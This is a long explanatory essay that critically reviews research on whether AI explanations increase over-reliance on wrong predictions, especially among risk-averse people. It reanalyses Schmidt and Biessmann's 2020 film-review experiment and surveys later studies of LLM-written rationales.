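# Do Explanations of Wrong AI Predictions Increase Bias Among Risk-Averse Decision Makers?

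## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Many AI systems advise people, such as judges, doctors and loan officers, who then make the decision. The software gives an answer and often some reasons for it. Designers added the reasons partly in the hope that people would use them to catch the software's mistakes. Several experiments have found that reasons can also make a mistaken answer easier to accept. One of these experiments, from 2020, reported that people who avoid gambles were the most affected.

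A book review shows how this can happen. In an experiment in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020), participants read reviews and pressed a button for positive or negative, with advice from an AI called Marvin. One review began with praise but ended badly and was negative on the whole. Marvin's answer was "positive", with a probability of 62.7%, and the screen accurately highlighted the opening praise in the colour of the positive button. Bansal and colleagues had also highlighted the most negative sentence, as a safeguard for cases where the AI's probability was low. They remark that without this second highlight, people could easily stop at the first sentence and overlook the ending.

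The 2020 finding comes from *Calibrating Human-AI Collaboration*, in which Philipp Schmidt and Felix Biessmann had crowdworkers judge film reviews in much the same way. The finding combines three claims in saying that explanations make people more likely to follow an AI's wrong predictions, and that this effect is strongest in risk-averse people.

1. Explanations raise over-reliance, meaning that people lean on the AI too much because of the explanation and not because of something else on the screen.
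2. The extra agreement falls on wrong predictions. Extra agreement with right ones would be a benefit.
3. The rise is larger in risk-averse people than in others.

Any of these could be false while the others are true. People might follow a wrong prediction just as often without an explanation, in which case the explanation would not be the cause. Or explanations might mislead everyone equally, in which case the harm would be real but unrelated to people's attitude to risk.

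### What the person sees and what the person does

A prediction is the AI's answer for one case, such as "positive review" or "high risk". It need not be about the future.

An explanation is information, separate from the prediction itself, about why the AI made that prediction, such as highlighted words, a list of weighted factors, or a written rationale. Researchers use the word for several different things, and users usually can't tell which one they are seeing. In explainable AI, the field that builds tools for making opaque models understandable, an explanation often comes from a second, simpler model that imitates the first, or from an estimate of which inputs mattered most. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, point out that such an explanation can never match the original model completely, because a perfect match would leave nothing opaque to explain.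 Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, apply the word to the supporting details that a language model gives along with its answer. These details are presented as reasons to believe the answer, and may have little to do with how the model arrived at it. One of the researchers picked the highlights on the book review by hand, to test explanations better than the software could produce.

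The confidence score is the AI's estimate of the probability that its prediction is right, which was 62.7% for the book review. If the scores are well calibrated, about 63 of every 100 predictions with that score are right. They often aren't, and Bansal and colleagues had to correct their model's scores before showing them to anyone. Schmidt and Biessmann use "transparency" for both explanations and confidence scores, although a low score is a sign that the prediction may be wrong, and an explanation, such as a highlighted sentence, is evidence offered for the prediction.

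Over-reliance is following the AI when it is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting it when it is right. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) defines both terms in nearly these words and adds that over-reliance is the more frequent error in experiments. The basic measure of over-reliance is the follow rate on wrong predictions, which is the share of cases the AI got wrong in which the person's final decision agrees with the AI.

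Overall agreement with an AI can't substitute for the follow rate on wrong predictions. Suppose an AI is right in 80 cases out of 100. Someone who accepts all 100 answers agrees with it every time and has a follow rate on wrong predictions of 100%. Someone who accepts the 80 right answers and rejects the 20 wrong ones agrees only 80% of the time but makes no mistakes. Trust can't substitute for the follow rate either, because a person may distrust a system and still have to use it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) separates trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour that an observer can record. Its literature search began with 729 results and ended with 22 peer-reviewed studies that met its criteria, including the requirement that a study measure over- or under-reliance by what people did.

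Kim and colleagues' experiment shows why both kinds of error need counting. They gave 308 people hard factual questions with two possible answers, together with a language model's answer, which was sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Where the response carried no links to sources, an explanation had these effects:

| Language model's answer | Agreement without explanation | Agreement with explanation |
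|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Right | 67.2% | 78.2% |

Explanations raised over-reliance by 4.6 percentage points and cut under-reliance by 11. At these rates, explanations would help people get more answers right if the model was right more than about 30% of the time. But Kim and colleagues chose questions on which people without help did worse than chance, so there was a lot of under-reliance to reduce. The calculation also treats every error as equally bad, which is reasonable for trivia but much less so for a decision to jail someone.

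### Two meanings of "algorithmic bias"

Schmidt and Biessmann call their effect "algorithmic bias", which they define as humans trusting an AI too much. They measured agreement with the model's predictions, so in the terms above the effect is over-reliance. Most readers will take "algorithmic bias" to mean group disparity, which is a difference in decisions or error rates between groups such as races or sexes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition* uses "bias" for a statistical feature of an AI model that can lead to discrimination against a person or a group. Schmidt and Biessmann come close to mixing the two senses when they give the example of a police officer who trusts "biased" predictions too much.

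*Extending the Fundamental Theorem of Biomedical Informatics for the AI era* lists the reinforcement of inequities and excessive trust in AI output as separate risks of medical AI. The European Commission's text of *Article 14* of the EU AI Act calls excessive reliance on AI output "automation bias" and requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to stay aware of this tendency.

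Over-reliance and group disparity can occur separately. Suppose a bank's AI advises on 100 loan applications from men and 100 from women, and 50 applicants in each group deserve a loan. In each group, the AI wrongly recommends refusing five deserving applicants and approving five undeserving ones. One loan officer accepts every recommendation, so her follow rate on wrong predictions is 100%. She over-relies on the AI but creates no group disparity, because 50 men and 50 women get loans, with ten mistakes in each group. A second officer corrects all 20 mistakes but also turns down ten deserving women whom the AI had rightly recommended. This officer never over-relies, but gives loans to 50 men and only 40 women.

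Taken alone, the 2020 result therefore doesn't show whether explanations make decisions less fair between groups. It would be relevant to fairness if an AI's mistakes affected one group more than another, or if people followed those mistakes more readily for one group. Schmidt and Biessmann could not test either condition with film reviews.

### Risk aversion and ambiguity aversion

Risk aversion is preferring a sure payment to a gamble with known odds and the same or a higher average payoff. For example, a coin toss that pays $10 or nothing pays $5 on average, so someone who chooses a sure $5 over the toss is risk averse. Someone who would still choose the sure $5 if the toss paid $12 or nothing is more risk averse.

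Ambiguity aversion is a preference for known odds over unknown ones. Suppose one bag holds equal numbers of red and blue chips, and another holds the same colors in an undisclosed mix. Someone who would rather bet on the first bag, for the same prize, is ambiguity averse. Most people are, to some degree. Psychologists treat ambiguity aversion and risk aversion as separate traits, and about a quarter of Schmidt and Biessmann's participants had one without the other.

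Neither definition involves computers or caution in the everyday sense. One could argue either way about whether someone who prefers a sure $5 will also rely on a machine's advice, so the question needs evidence. Schmidt and Biessmann investigated it because explanations and confidence scores are both meant to reduce a user's uncertainty, so people who differ in how they tolerate uncertainty might respond to them differently.

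The claim about risk-averse people concerns an interaction, which is a difference in the size of an effect between two groups of people or cases. Suppose explanations raise the rate at which people follow wrong predictions from 40% to 55% among risk-averse people and from 40% to 45% among everyone else. The effects are 15 and 5 percentage points, so the interaction is 10 points. An experimenter has to test that 10-point difference directly. A clear effect in one group and a weaker or doubtful one in the other do not establish it, because two noisy estimates can differ by chance.

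### The hope that explanations expose errors

According to Afroogh and colleagues, explainable AI became an organised field in 2016, when DARPA, the research agency of the US defence department, set up a programme to study the opacity of AI models. In the same year the European Union adopted its data protection regulation, the GDPR, which many read as creating a right to an explanation of algorithmic decisions. The DARPA programme mainly aimed to gain users' trust, but many researchers wanted that trust to be selective. Bansal and colleagues write that an explanation should help the responsible human know when to believe the AI and when to be sceptical, for instance when the explanation doesn't "make sense".

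It is sensible to expect explanations to help people catch wrong predictions. A person who sees only a prediction can check it only against her own opinion of the case. An explanation breaks the answer into parts, and if the answer is wrong, at least one part should be faulty, such as an irrelevant word, a factor that should not count, or a false statement. But she can catch the mistake only if the fault is visible in the explanation and she reads closely enough, and knows enough, to see it.

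Explanations can sometimes expose a wrong answer and make people less likely to accept it. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, one question asked whether more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil. The model wrongly answered "yes", then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which make the share about half. Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves like this. People agreed with those answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% when the explanation for a wrong answer was consistent. This difference fits the idea that contradictions help people notice errors, although it rests on only three questions, which may have differed from the rest in other ways. The benefit is also limited, because the other nine explanations had no contradiction to find.

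Early studies were less encouraging than they seemed. Several reported that people made better decisions when an AI explained its advice, but Bansal and colleagues noticed that the AI in these studies was much more accurate than the people. In one study, on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51.1% of the time on their own and 74.6% with the AI's help, while the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. Anyone who agreed with such an AI more often would have improved, even without reading its explanations or catching any of its errors.

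Bansal and colleagues chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as the participants. On these cases, adding explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over showing the prediction and confidence score alone. On beer reviews and law-school admission questions, explaining only the AI's preferred answer helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong. But on book reviews, the same kind of explanation improved performance by 5% when the AI was wrong. The review that opens with praise therefore shows how an explanation can mislead, but it does not represent the average effect, even in the set of reviews it came from.

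### Where a person signs off

Regulators have still built on this hope. In the United States, some software that advises clinicians is exempt from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, clinicians must be able to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they need not rely mainly on them. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance from the regulator of drugs and medical devices, says that software for urgent decisions fails this condition because a clinician is unlikely to have time for the review. Lack of time is a fair concern, but a clinician with an hour to spare could still read a rationale, find every statement in it true, and miss a fact that it leaves out.

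The same arrangement, in which software advises and a person answers for the result, occurs when a judge sets bail using a reoffending score or a manager reads a ranked list of job applicants. The person is there to stop the AI's mistakes. If the explanation makes her more likely to accept them, they take effect with a human's approval. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* warns of machine bias reinforced "under the guise of human agency". Many such mistakes also stay hidden, because a defendant jailed on a wrong "high risk" prediction cannot show that he would have stayed out of trouble, and an applicant refused a loan cannot show that he would have repaid it.

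The claim about risk aversion, if true, adds a further problem, because the same case could be decided differently depending on who handled it. Schmidt and Biessmann suggest measuring users' attitudes to risk and setting the level of transparency accordingly. A court or a hospital would then have to test its judges or doctors on their willingness to gamble, and a study of crowdworkers reading film reviews is weak evidence for requiring that.

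## The 2020 experiment behind the claim

Schmidt and Biessmann presented their experiment at a machine-learning conference in August 2020. Two experiments from 2019 had already given them reason to look for over-reliance. In the first, described in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems* (Schmidt and Biessmann, 2019), they asked crowdworkers to label film reviews as positive or negative. Some workers saw plain text, and others saw the same text with three words highlighted to reflect a model's prediction, which was not shown. With the better of two highlighting methods, accuracy rose from 78.0% to 84.5%, and the average time per review fell from 8.9 seconds to 6.7.

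The same highlights also pulled people towards the model's mistakes. Schmidt and Biessmann measured this with a "trust coefficient", which compares how much information people's labels carry about the model's predictions with how much they carry about the right answers. A value above one means the labels followed the model more closely than they followed the truth. The coefficient was 0.713 without highlights and 1.215 with them.

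For the second experiment, reported in *A psychophysics approach for quantitative comparison of interpretable computer vision models*, Biessmann and Refiano (2019) showed 62 people photographs of faces with most of the pixels hidden and asked whether each face was angry or happy. They used three explanation methods in turn to choose which pixels to reveal. The method that made people most accurate also appeared to make them give the model's answer more often when the model was wrong, though Biessmann and Refiano describe this only as a trend.

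In the 2019 film-review experiment, the model was right about 87% of the time and unaided people 78%. Bansal and colleagues noticed the same kind of imbalance in other early studies. The researchers removed the model's accuracy advantage for the 2020 experiment.

### Gambles first, then film reviews

Schmidt and Biessmann recruited 248 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The workers began with a series of choices between a sure $0.25 and a lottery that could pay from $0.25 to $6.25. In half of the choices they could see the odds of winning, and in the other half the screen hid some of the odds. Schmidt and Biessmann fitted a standard formula to each worker's choices and used it to classify the worker's attitudes to risk and to ambiguity:

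| | Ambiguity averse | Ambiguity tolerant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk averse | 103 | 45 | 148 |
| Risk tolerant | 21 | 79 | 100 |

The workers then labelled 50 IMDb film reviews, half of them positive and half negative. A review counted as negative if the reviewer had given the film fewer than five stars out of ten, and as positive if they had given it more than six. Some reviews were easy to label, but others were so unclear that only half of the people in earlier research had labelled them correctly.

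Schmidt and Biessmann chose the 50 reviews so that the AI was right on exactly 40. It misclassified five negative reviews and five positive ones. The AI was right on 87% of the full set of test reviews, so the workers saw more mistakes than a typical user would. Its 80% accuracy on the 50 chosen reviews was close to that of unaided people, who score between 75% and 80% on similar reviews, so someone who accepted every prediction would do about as well as someone who ignored them all. The workers never learned the right answers, so they couldn't use feedback to estimate how often the AI was wrong.

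Schmidt and Biessmann randomly assigned each worker to one of three conditions for the whole task. The control group saw only the text of the review. A second group also saw the AI's prediction and three highlighted words. A third group saw all of this plus the AI's confidence score. Because the control group saw no prediction, any difference between it and the other groups combines the effect of the prediction with the effect of the highlights.

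### How the software chose the highlighted words

The AI was a simple model, even for 2020. It gave every word a weight, added up the weights of the words in a review, and converted the total into a probability that the review was positive. Word order made no difference. Schmidt and Biessmann also removed very common words beforehand. Standard lists of such words include "not", so if they used one, "not good" would have reached the model as "good".

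To choose the highlights, the software used a large set of other reviews to measure how strongly each word was associated with each of the model's two possible predictions, rather than drawing directly on the model's weights. "Hilarious", for example, might appear mostly in reviews that the model labelled positive. For each of the 50 reviews, the software then scored the words by how strongly they were associated with the predicted label and how prominent they were in the review, and highlighted the three with the highest scores.

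The highlights therefore always supported the prediction, even when it was wrong. If the model classified a scornful review as positive, the worker saw three words typical of positive reviews highlighted, and none of the scornful ones. Schmidt and Biessmann had no safeguard like Bansal and colleagues' second highlight, so a worker could catch a mistake only by noticing the words the software had not highlighted.

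They chose this method partly because it had done better in 2019 than LIME, a popular technique that deletes words from a text to see how the prediction changes. But it also had a higher trust coefficient, 1.215 compared with LIME's 0.961. The 2020 experiment therefore tested a kind of explanation that had already led people to over-rely on the AI when judging this kind of review. Other kinds of explanation might do less harm.

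### More agreement without more accuracy

Workers who saw the prediction and highlights agreed with the AI significantly more often than the control group did (p < 0.001), as did workers who also saw the confidence score. The p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if the true effect were zero. Accuracy did not change significantly, and if anything it fell slightly.

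Schmidt and Biessmann then separated the AI's wrong predictions from its right ones. On the ten wrong predictions, workers who saw the AI's output agreed with it more and were less accurate than the control group (p < 0.001 for both). These are the same result, because with only two possible labels, agreeing with a wrong prediction meant giving a wrong answer. On the 40 right predictions, agreement did not change significantly. Schmidt and Biessmann concluded that the overall rise in agreement came mainly from cases where the AI was wrong.

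That conclusion holds for rates but is doubtful for the number of reviews. Following one more right prediction adds a correct label and following one more wrong prediction removes one, so if accuracy stays level, the two increases must be equal. Suppose the AI's output leads a worker to follow four more predictions with no change in her accuracy. Two of the four must be right and two wrong. Two more out of 40 right predictions is a rise of 5 percentage points, which is easy to miss in noisy data, while two more out of ten wrong predictions is a rise of 20 points. The lack of a significant effect on right predictions therefore doesn't show that workers ignored the AI when it was right. Since accuracy fell only slightly, they probably followed nearly as many extra right predictions as wrong ones.

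Agreement with a wrong prediction also does not prove that the AI misled anyone, since the worker might have made the same mistake alone. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) uses a stricter measure, which counts over-reliance only when a person first answers correctly and then switches to match wrong advice. Schmidt and Biessmann did not collect first answers, but their control group makes up for much of this because it shows how often people give the AI's wrong answer without having seen it. The other groups' increase above that rate is an effect of what they saw on the screen, but nobody can tell which workers were misled.

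Nobody knows in advance which predictions are wrong, so the researchers also looked for a pattern that designers could use. They ranked the reviews by the AI's uncertainty, which is greatest when its probability is close to 50%, and split them into two halves. Seeing the AI's output made workers more accurate on the more certain half (p < 0.001) but less accurate on the less certain half (p = 0.018), even though one group could see the low confidence scores. Schmidt and Biessmann advise designers to be careful about showing such information when a model is uncertain.

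The evidence for harm on uncertain cases is weaker than it looks from the p-value of 0.018. It comes from a chi-square test, which compares counts, and the obvious things to count here are the labels. Only 248 people produced the roughly 12,400 labels, and 50 labels from one careless worker are not independent evidence. Makin and Orban de Xivry (2019), in *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for*, warn that counting observations instead of people makes results look more significant than they are. If Schmidt and Biessmann counted labels, their result might not be significant after a proper correction.

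They also found that workers agreed with the AI less when it was uncertain, and took this to mean that uncertainty reduces over-reliance. A simpler explanation is that a model is usually wrong more often when it is uncertain, so a competent reader will disagree with it more often on those reviews, whether or not she has seen its predictions.

### The split by attitude to risk

The paper's main finding is that, among the 148 risk-averse workers, those who saw the AI's output agreed with it more than those in the control group did (p < 0.001) and were less accurate. Schmidt and Biessmann call this combination "a sign of blind trust". They describe agreement among the 100 risk-tolerant workers as "less affected" (p = 0.003).

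The effect on risk-averse workers was strongest in the group that saw the prediction and highlights without the confidence score. Schmidt and Biessmann suggest that showing the score reduces the effect, which is plausible. But they report no test of the difference between the groups with and without the score, so the difference in their chart could be due to chance.

Attitude to ambiguity made no significant difference. Schmidt and Biessmann had expected it might, because earlier research had linked tolerance of ambiguity to trust between people. They infer that the trait matters less for trust in an AI, but admit that some of their groups were too small to reveal an effect.

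The smallest group was the 21 workers who were risk tolerant but ambiguity averse. When they saw the AI's output, they agreed with it less and became more accurate, the reverse of what happened to workers who were averse to both. There were only about seven of them in each of the three conditions, so this reversal could easily be due to chance. But they make up a fifth of the risk-tolerant group, so a few unusual people may account for part of the main result, the gap between risk-averse and risk-tolerant workers.

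### What the totals imply about wrong predictions

The claim that explanations of wrong predictions mislead risk-averse people most involves both the AI's mistakes and the person's attitude to risk, but Schmidt and Biessmann report results for these separately. They give the effect of explanations on wrong predictions for all workers together, and the effect on each risk group for all predictions together. They never report how often risk-averse workers followed wrong predictions, but their results are enough to work out whether explanations raised or lowered that rate.

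Measuring how often a person agrees with an AI would not show how often that person is right, so accuracy has to be measured too. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022) point out in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* that if an AI is right two thirds of the time, a person who follows two thirds of its advice could be right anywhere from a third of the time to every time.

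In the 2020 experiment, 80% of the AI's predictions were right and 20% were wrong. Let M be a worker's overall agreement with the AI and A her accuracy. Let R be the share of right predictions she follows, and W the share of wrong ones, which is her follow rate on wrong predictions. She agrees with the AI whenever she follows it:

M = 0.8R + 0.2W

She is accurate when she follows a right prediction or rejects a wrong one:

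A = 0.8R + 0.2(1 − W)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes R and leaves M − A = 0.4W − 0.2. Therefore:

W = (M − A + 0.2) / 0.4

The formula needs a task with only two possible answers, because otherwise a person could reject a wrong prediction and still be wrong. The figures below are invented to show how it works:

| Invented example | Without the AI's output | With the AI's output |
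|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI (M) | 75% | 85% |
| Accuracy (A) | 80% | 78% |
| Right predictions followed, out of 40 | 33.75 | 35.75 |
| Wrong predictions followed, out of 10 | 3.75 | 6.75 |
| Follow rate on wrong predictions (W) | 37.5% | 67.5% |

Accuracy falls by only two points, but the rate at which workers follow wrong predictions rises by 30 points. By following the AI more often, the average worker gains two correct labels when it is right and loses three when it is wrong.

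If workers agree with the AI more often, they must also be following a larger share of its wrong predictions, unless their accuracy rises by at least as much as their agreement. Among risk-averse workers, agreement rose and accuracy fell, so they must have followed more of the AI's mistakes. This part of the claim holds for the workers in the experiment, although Schmidt and Biessmann never state it directly.

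The size of the change is harder to determine, because the paper charts agreement and accuracy for the risk groups but doesn't give the figures. Even with exact figures, dividing by 0.4 would make any random error in M − A two and a half times as large, and comparing the risk groups would mean subtracting one of these noisy estimates from another. Counting directly from the original data would be much better.

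The counts are published for a more recent experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), which compared a bare AI recommendation with one that broke the advice down by type of input and added written explanations. With the added detail, people followed right advice or overrode wrong advice in 66.9% of cases, up from 61.8%. They accepted right advice 77.4% of the time, up from 67.8%, but they also accepted wrong advice 64.6% of the time, up from 56.2%. Accuracy improved because the AI was right in about three quarters of cases. The same change in behaviour would have made people less accurate if the AI had been mostly wrong.

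### The missing test of the difference

The experiment has not shown that explanations affected risk-averse workers more than risk-tolerant ones. Schmidt and Biessmann's abstract states that susceptibility "significantly depends on annotators' affinity to risk". The evidence is two p-values, below 0.001 for one group and 0.003 for the other. Each probably compares workers who saw the AI's output with a control group of the same risk type. If so, the p-values show that the effect in each group is unlikely to be zero, but not that the two effects differ.

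This mistake is very common, and Makin and Orban de Xivry include it in their list of ten. *Reporting and misreporting of sex differences in the biological sciences* examined studies of whether a treatment affects males and females differently, and found that only 29% had tested the difference directly. Most of the others noted only that the result was significant in one sex and not in the other.

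Calin-Jageman and Cumming (2019), in *Estimation for Better Inference in Neuroscience*, describe a famous experiment in which researchers gave people a nasal spray containing either the hormone oxytocin or a placebo and had them play games for money. Oxytocin had a significant effect on how much people invested in a game that required trust (p = 0.04) and no detectable effect in a game that involved only risk (p = 0.98). A direct test of the difference between the two games gave a p-value of 0.23, so the difference could easily have been chance, even though it had seemed obvious that oxytocin affected trust specifically. Schmidt and Biessmann have weaker evidence of a difference, since their p-values are much closer together and both are significant.

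Their two groups also differed in size, and a larger group gives a smaller p-value for the same effect. Converting p-values into standard errors shows roughly how much this matters. *It's not just p=0.048 vs. p=0.052* (2019) uses this method to show that two identical experiments can easily produce p-values of 0.2 and 0.005. A p-value of 0.003 means that the estimated effect is about 2.97 standard errors from zero. If the AI's output had exactly the same effect on risk-averse workers, the standard error would be smaller by a factor of about 1.22 (the square root of 1.48), because there were 148 of them and only 100 risk-tolerant workers. The effect would then be 3.6 standard errors from zero, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.0003. This is consistent with the "p < 0.001" that Schmidt and Biessmann reported for risk-averse workers.

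The published p-values are therefore what one would expect if both groups had responded identically. The calculation is approximate because it assumes that workers in the two groups varied equally and were split among the three conditions in the same proportions. Schmidt and Biessmann raised the first p-value to correct for multiple comparisons, but 0.0003 would stay below 0.001 even if tripled.

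The two effects may still have differed in size. The p-value reported as "p < 0.001" could be far smaller than 0.001, and Schmidt and Biessmann describe a larger shift among risk-averse workers. But by the same rough calculation, that shift would have to be almost twice as large as the one among risk-tolerant workers for the difference between them to reach the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

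The p = 0.003 result could not be a test of the interaction, even if their loosely worded sentence about the risk-tolerant group is read generously as a comparison between the two risk groups. They used a Mann-Whitney test, which ranks people by a single number. Each worker saw only one condition, so no worker has an individual shift between conditions to rank. Testing the interaction requires a single analysis that includes both risk groups, with and without the AI's output, and usually a much larger sample than detecting the overall effect does.

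The comparison has two further problems. Schmidt and Biessmann split the groups at exact risk neutrality, so a worker who was very slightly risk averse counts the same as one who refused nearly every gamble. They also could not assign people to be risk averse, so the risk-averse workers may have differed from the others in age, education or reading skill, any of which might explain a difference in how they used the AI. On its project page, BHT's *transparency in machine learning*, Biessmann's research group in Berlin states the result more cautiously than the abstract does, writing that traits such as risk aversion "can alter" the effect of transparency on trust.

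### Ten mistakes about films

Everyone in the experiment labelled the same 50 reviews, and the AI was wrong on only ten of them. If one of those ten had unusually persuasive highlights, that review alone could change the follow rate for wrong predictions by up to 10 percentage points. Recruiting thousands more workers would not help, because they would see the same ten mistakes. An experimenter would need a larger and more varied set of wrong predictions.

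The stakes were also low. Schmidt and Biessmann describe real payouts for the gambles but no bonus for correct labels, and mislabeling a film review harms no one. A tired worker could reasonably click on whatever the AI suggested. It is also unclear why risk aversion should influence someone's answers when a wrong answer has no penalty.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people could ask for AI advice or saw it by default. The advice was usually wrong. When the researchers paid people for accuracy, they asked for less advice and gave more accurate answers, but they were still far less willing to say "I don't know" than people who had no AI. Higher stakes would probably have reduced the over-reliance that Schmidt and Biessmann found, but not removed it. It is unknown whether they would have reduced it equally for risk-averse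 and risk-tolerant people.

Finally, the cases were film reviews, not people, so the workers could not have created a group disparity by over-relying on the AI.

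## Does the explanation do the harm, or the prediction?

In the 2020 film-review experiment, the control group saw no AI output, and everyone else saw both a prediction and highlighted words. Either could have pulled workers towards the wrong answer. Someone who sees "positive" beside a muddled review may accept that label regardless of which words are highlighted.

Suppose people give the AI's wrong answer 40% of the time when they can't see it, and 60% of the time when they see both the prediction and the highlights. If people who see only the prediction give that answer 58% of the time, the highlights account for 2 of the 20 extra percentage points. If they give it 42% of the time, the highlights account for 18. Schmidt and Biessmann had no group that saw only the prediction, so their results fit both cases equally well.

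The remedy depends on whether the highlights or the prediction causes the harm. Removing the highlights and keeping the prediction helps only if the highlights are the cause.

Highlights can mislead people who never see a prediction. Workers in Schmidt and Biessmann's 2019 experiment saw highlighted text without the model's prediction, and the highlights still shifted their labels towards the model's mistakes. But those workers could guess the prediction from three highlighted words such as "hilarious". Highlights add less information when the prediction is also on the screen, so their effect could then be much smaller than it was in 2019.

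### The companion study

Schmidt and Biessmann also ran an experiment with Timm Teubner, described in *Transparency and Trust in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2020), that comes closer to separating the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction. They asked 200 people to label short texts as positive or negative, and showed every participant the AI's prediction. They varied the highlighted words and the confidence score separately, so participants saw neither, one or both (a 2×2 design). Because everyone saw the prediction, it can't explain a difference between people with highlights and people without them.

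When the AI was right, highlights made people follow it less, multiplying the odds of following by about 0.70 (−0.358 in log-odds). When it was wrong, highlights had almost no net effect, multiplying the odds by about 1.08 (+0.078 in log-odds). The odds are the share of cases in which people follow the AI divided by the share in which they don't, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm.

Overall, people gave a wrong answer on 6.2% of the AI's right predictions and on 37.4% of its wrong ones. Those figures can serve as a starting point for converting the estimates into percentages:

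| | Starting follow rate | After the estimated effect of highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Right predictions | 93.8% | 91.4% |
| Wrong predictions | 37.4% | 39.2% |

The conversion gives only a rough idea of the effect's size, because the true baseline is how often people without highlights followed the AI. Highlights apparently did not help people catch the AI's mistakes, and did not make people much more likely to accept them either. The main harm from highlights was some extra under-reliance on the AI.

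This is close to the opposite of what the film-review experiment seemed to show. In *Do we trust AI more if it's more transparent?*, a short summary for general readers, Biessmann, Teubner and Schmidt conclude that transparency does not necessarily increase trust and can reduce it. They also report that the AI's predictions were often correct but had very low confidence scores, and that people who saw these scores tended to reject the predictions. Low scores can therefore lead people to reject correct predictions as well as wrong ones.

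The sixfold gap in people's error rates, 37.4% against 6.2%, can't be attributed entirely to wrong predictions, because texts that confuse a model often confuse people too. The companion study had no group without a prediction to show how many of those mistakes people would have made anyway.

The two experiments suggest that much of the over-reliance in the film-review experiment came from the prediction. That inference is shaky, because it compares different people labelling different texts. The researchers also recruited and paid people differently in the two studies. They describe no bonus for correct labels in the film-review experiment. According to Biessmann and colleagues' summary, people in the companion study earned money for each correct label, although the full paper describes the pay differently. If people did earn more for accuracy in the companion study, they had more reason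 to read the texts and less reason to rely on the highlights.

Highlights can also mislead people in individual cases even when their average effect is near zero. In an example from Schmidt, Biessmann and Teubner, accuracy on a text with a negation was 85% without highlights and 76% with them. One possible explanation is that highlighting "good" in "not good" draws attention to the word that supports the wrong label, so readers may skip "not".

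The example shows how highlights might mislead, but it is weak evidence that they did. If about 100 people labelled the text in each version, a gap of nine points is only about 1.6 standard errors, which chance could produce. The researchers also had many texts to pick an example from. But a model that repeatedly makes the same kind of mistake, such as missing negations, could produce many cases like this one, and a test with few such texts would miss the problem.

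### When a language model writes the reasons

Highlighted words offer little argument for a prediction, but most recent experiments use a language model, which can write a fluent paragraph in support of any answer. The wording around a recommendation can change decisions even when the recommendation stays the same. In *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026), 240 people ranked three pharmaceutical stocks, and an AI then argued for a ranking that the researchers had picked in advance. When the AI tailored its arguments to the person's values and circumstances, 59.2% of people reconsidered their ranking, compared with 35.0% when it did not. The AI's recommendation and underlying evidence were the same in both conditions, and people did not rate the tailored AI as more trustworthy or more correct. But several rankings were defensible, so moving towards the AI's choice was not necessarily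 a mistake.

*The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment that had the comparison groups the 2020 experiment lacked. The researchers worked with MIT Solve, which runs funding competitions for projects with a social purpose. The 228 evaluators, 72 experts and 156 community volunteers, decided which of 48 entries to a global health competition should go on to the next round. The language model GPT-4 recommended passing or failing each entry. The researchers randomly assigned each evaluator to two of three conditions: no AI, the recommendation alone, or the recommendation with a written rationale.

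The recommendation had an effect even without a rationale. Evaluators who received AI advice, with or without a rationale, were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry than evaluators who received none. Lane and colleagues call a criterion objective if it concerns measurable facts and subjective if it depends on personal judgement, as originality does. When the AI recommended a fail on a subjective criterion, evaluators were 12 percentage points more likely to follow it if they saw the rationale. When it recommended a pass, or a fail on an objective criterion, adding the rationale made no detectable difference. The pattern was the same for experts and non-experts.

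These results show more compliance with the AI, which is harmful only if the advice is wrong. In later analyses, the researchers checked this by comparing the evaluators' decisions with independent experts' decisions. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025), which covers 3,002 decisions, Lane and colleagues report that rationales increased compliance but did not improve decisions compared with the recommendation alone. The rationales must therefore have led evaluators to follow about as many additional wrong recommendations as right ones.

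According to the newest abstract of the study, which the innovation research group TECHNIS published for a seminar in November 2026, evaluators who saw rationales were especially likely to follow recommendations to reject, "substantially increasing false negatives". Wright (2026) explains in *AI explanations may do more harm than good* that these false negatives are entries that the evaluators rejected but the expert panel would have advanced. So the rationales did increase over-reliance, at least on wrong recommendations to reject.

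The versions differ on whether evaluators with rationales did better than evaluators with no AI. In the 2025 paper, both groups with AI outperformed people working alone. The 2026 abstract reports that only recommendations without narrative explanations improved decisions. In both versions, adding written reasons did not improve the decisions. "Wrong" here means that the experts disagreed, and nobody knows which of the rejected projects would have succeeded.

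*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) found a milder version of the same pattern in a task with known answers. Its 320 participants judged from a table of facts whether a student had passed a course or whether a person's income was above a certain level. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and three quarters also saw a written explanation, which was neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive. The prediction for each case was the same in every condition.

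People followed the AI at different rates across the conditions (p = 0.03), and explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong predictions. Accuracy did not differ significantly (p = 0.44), although the researchers had expected it to fall as the explanations became more persuasive. In an exploratory analysis, which needs confirmation, the more persuasive explanations seemed to make people slower and worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

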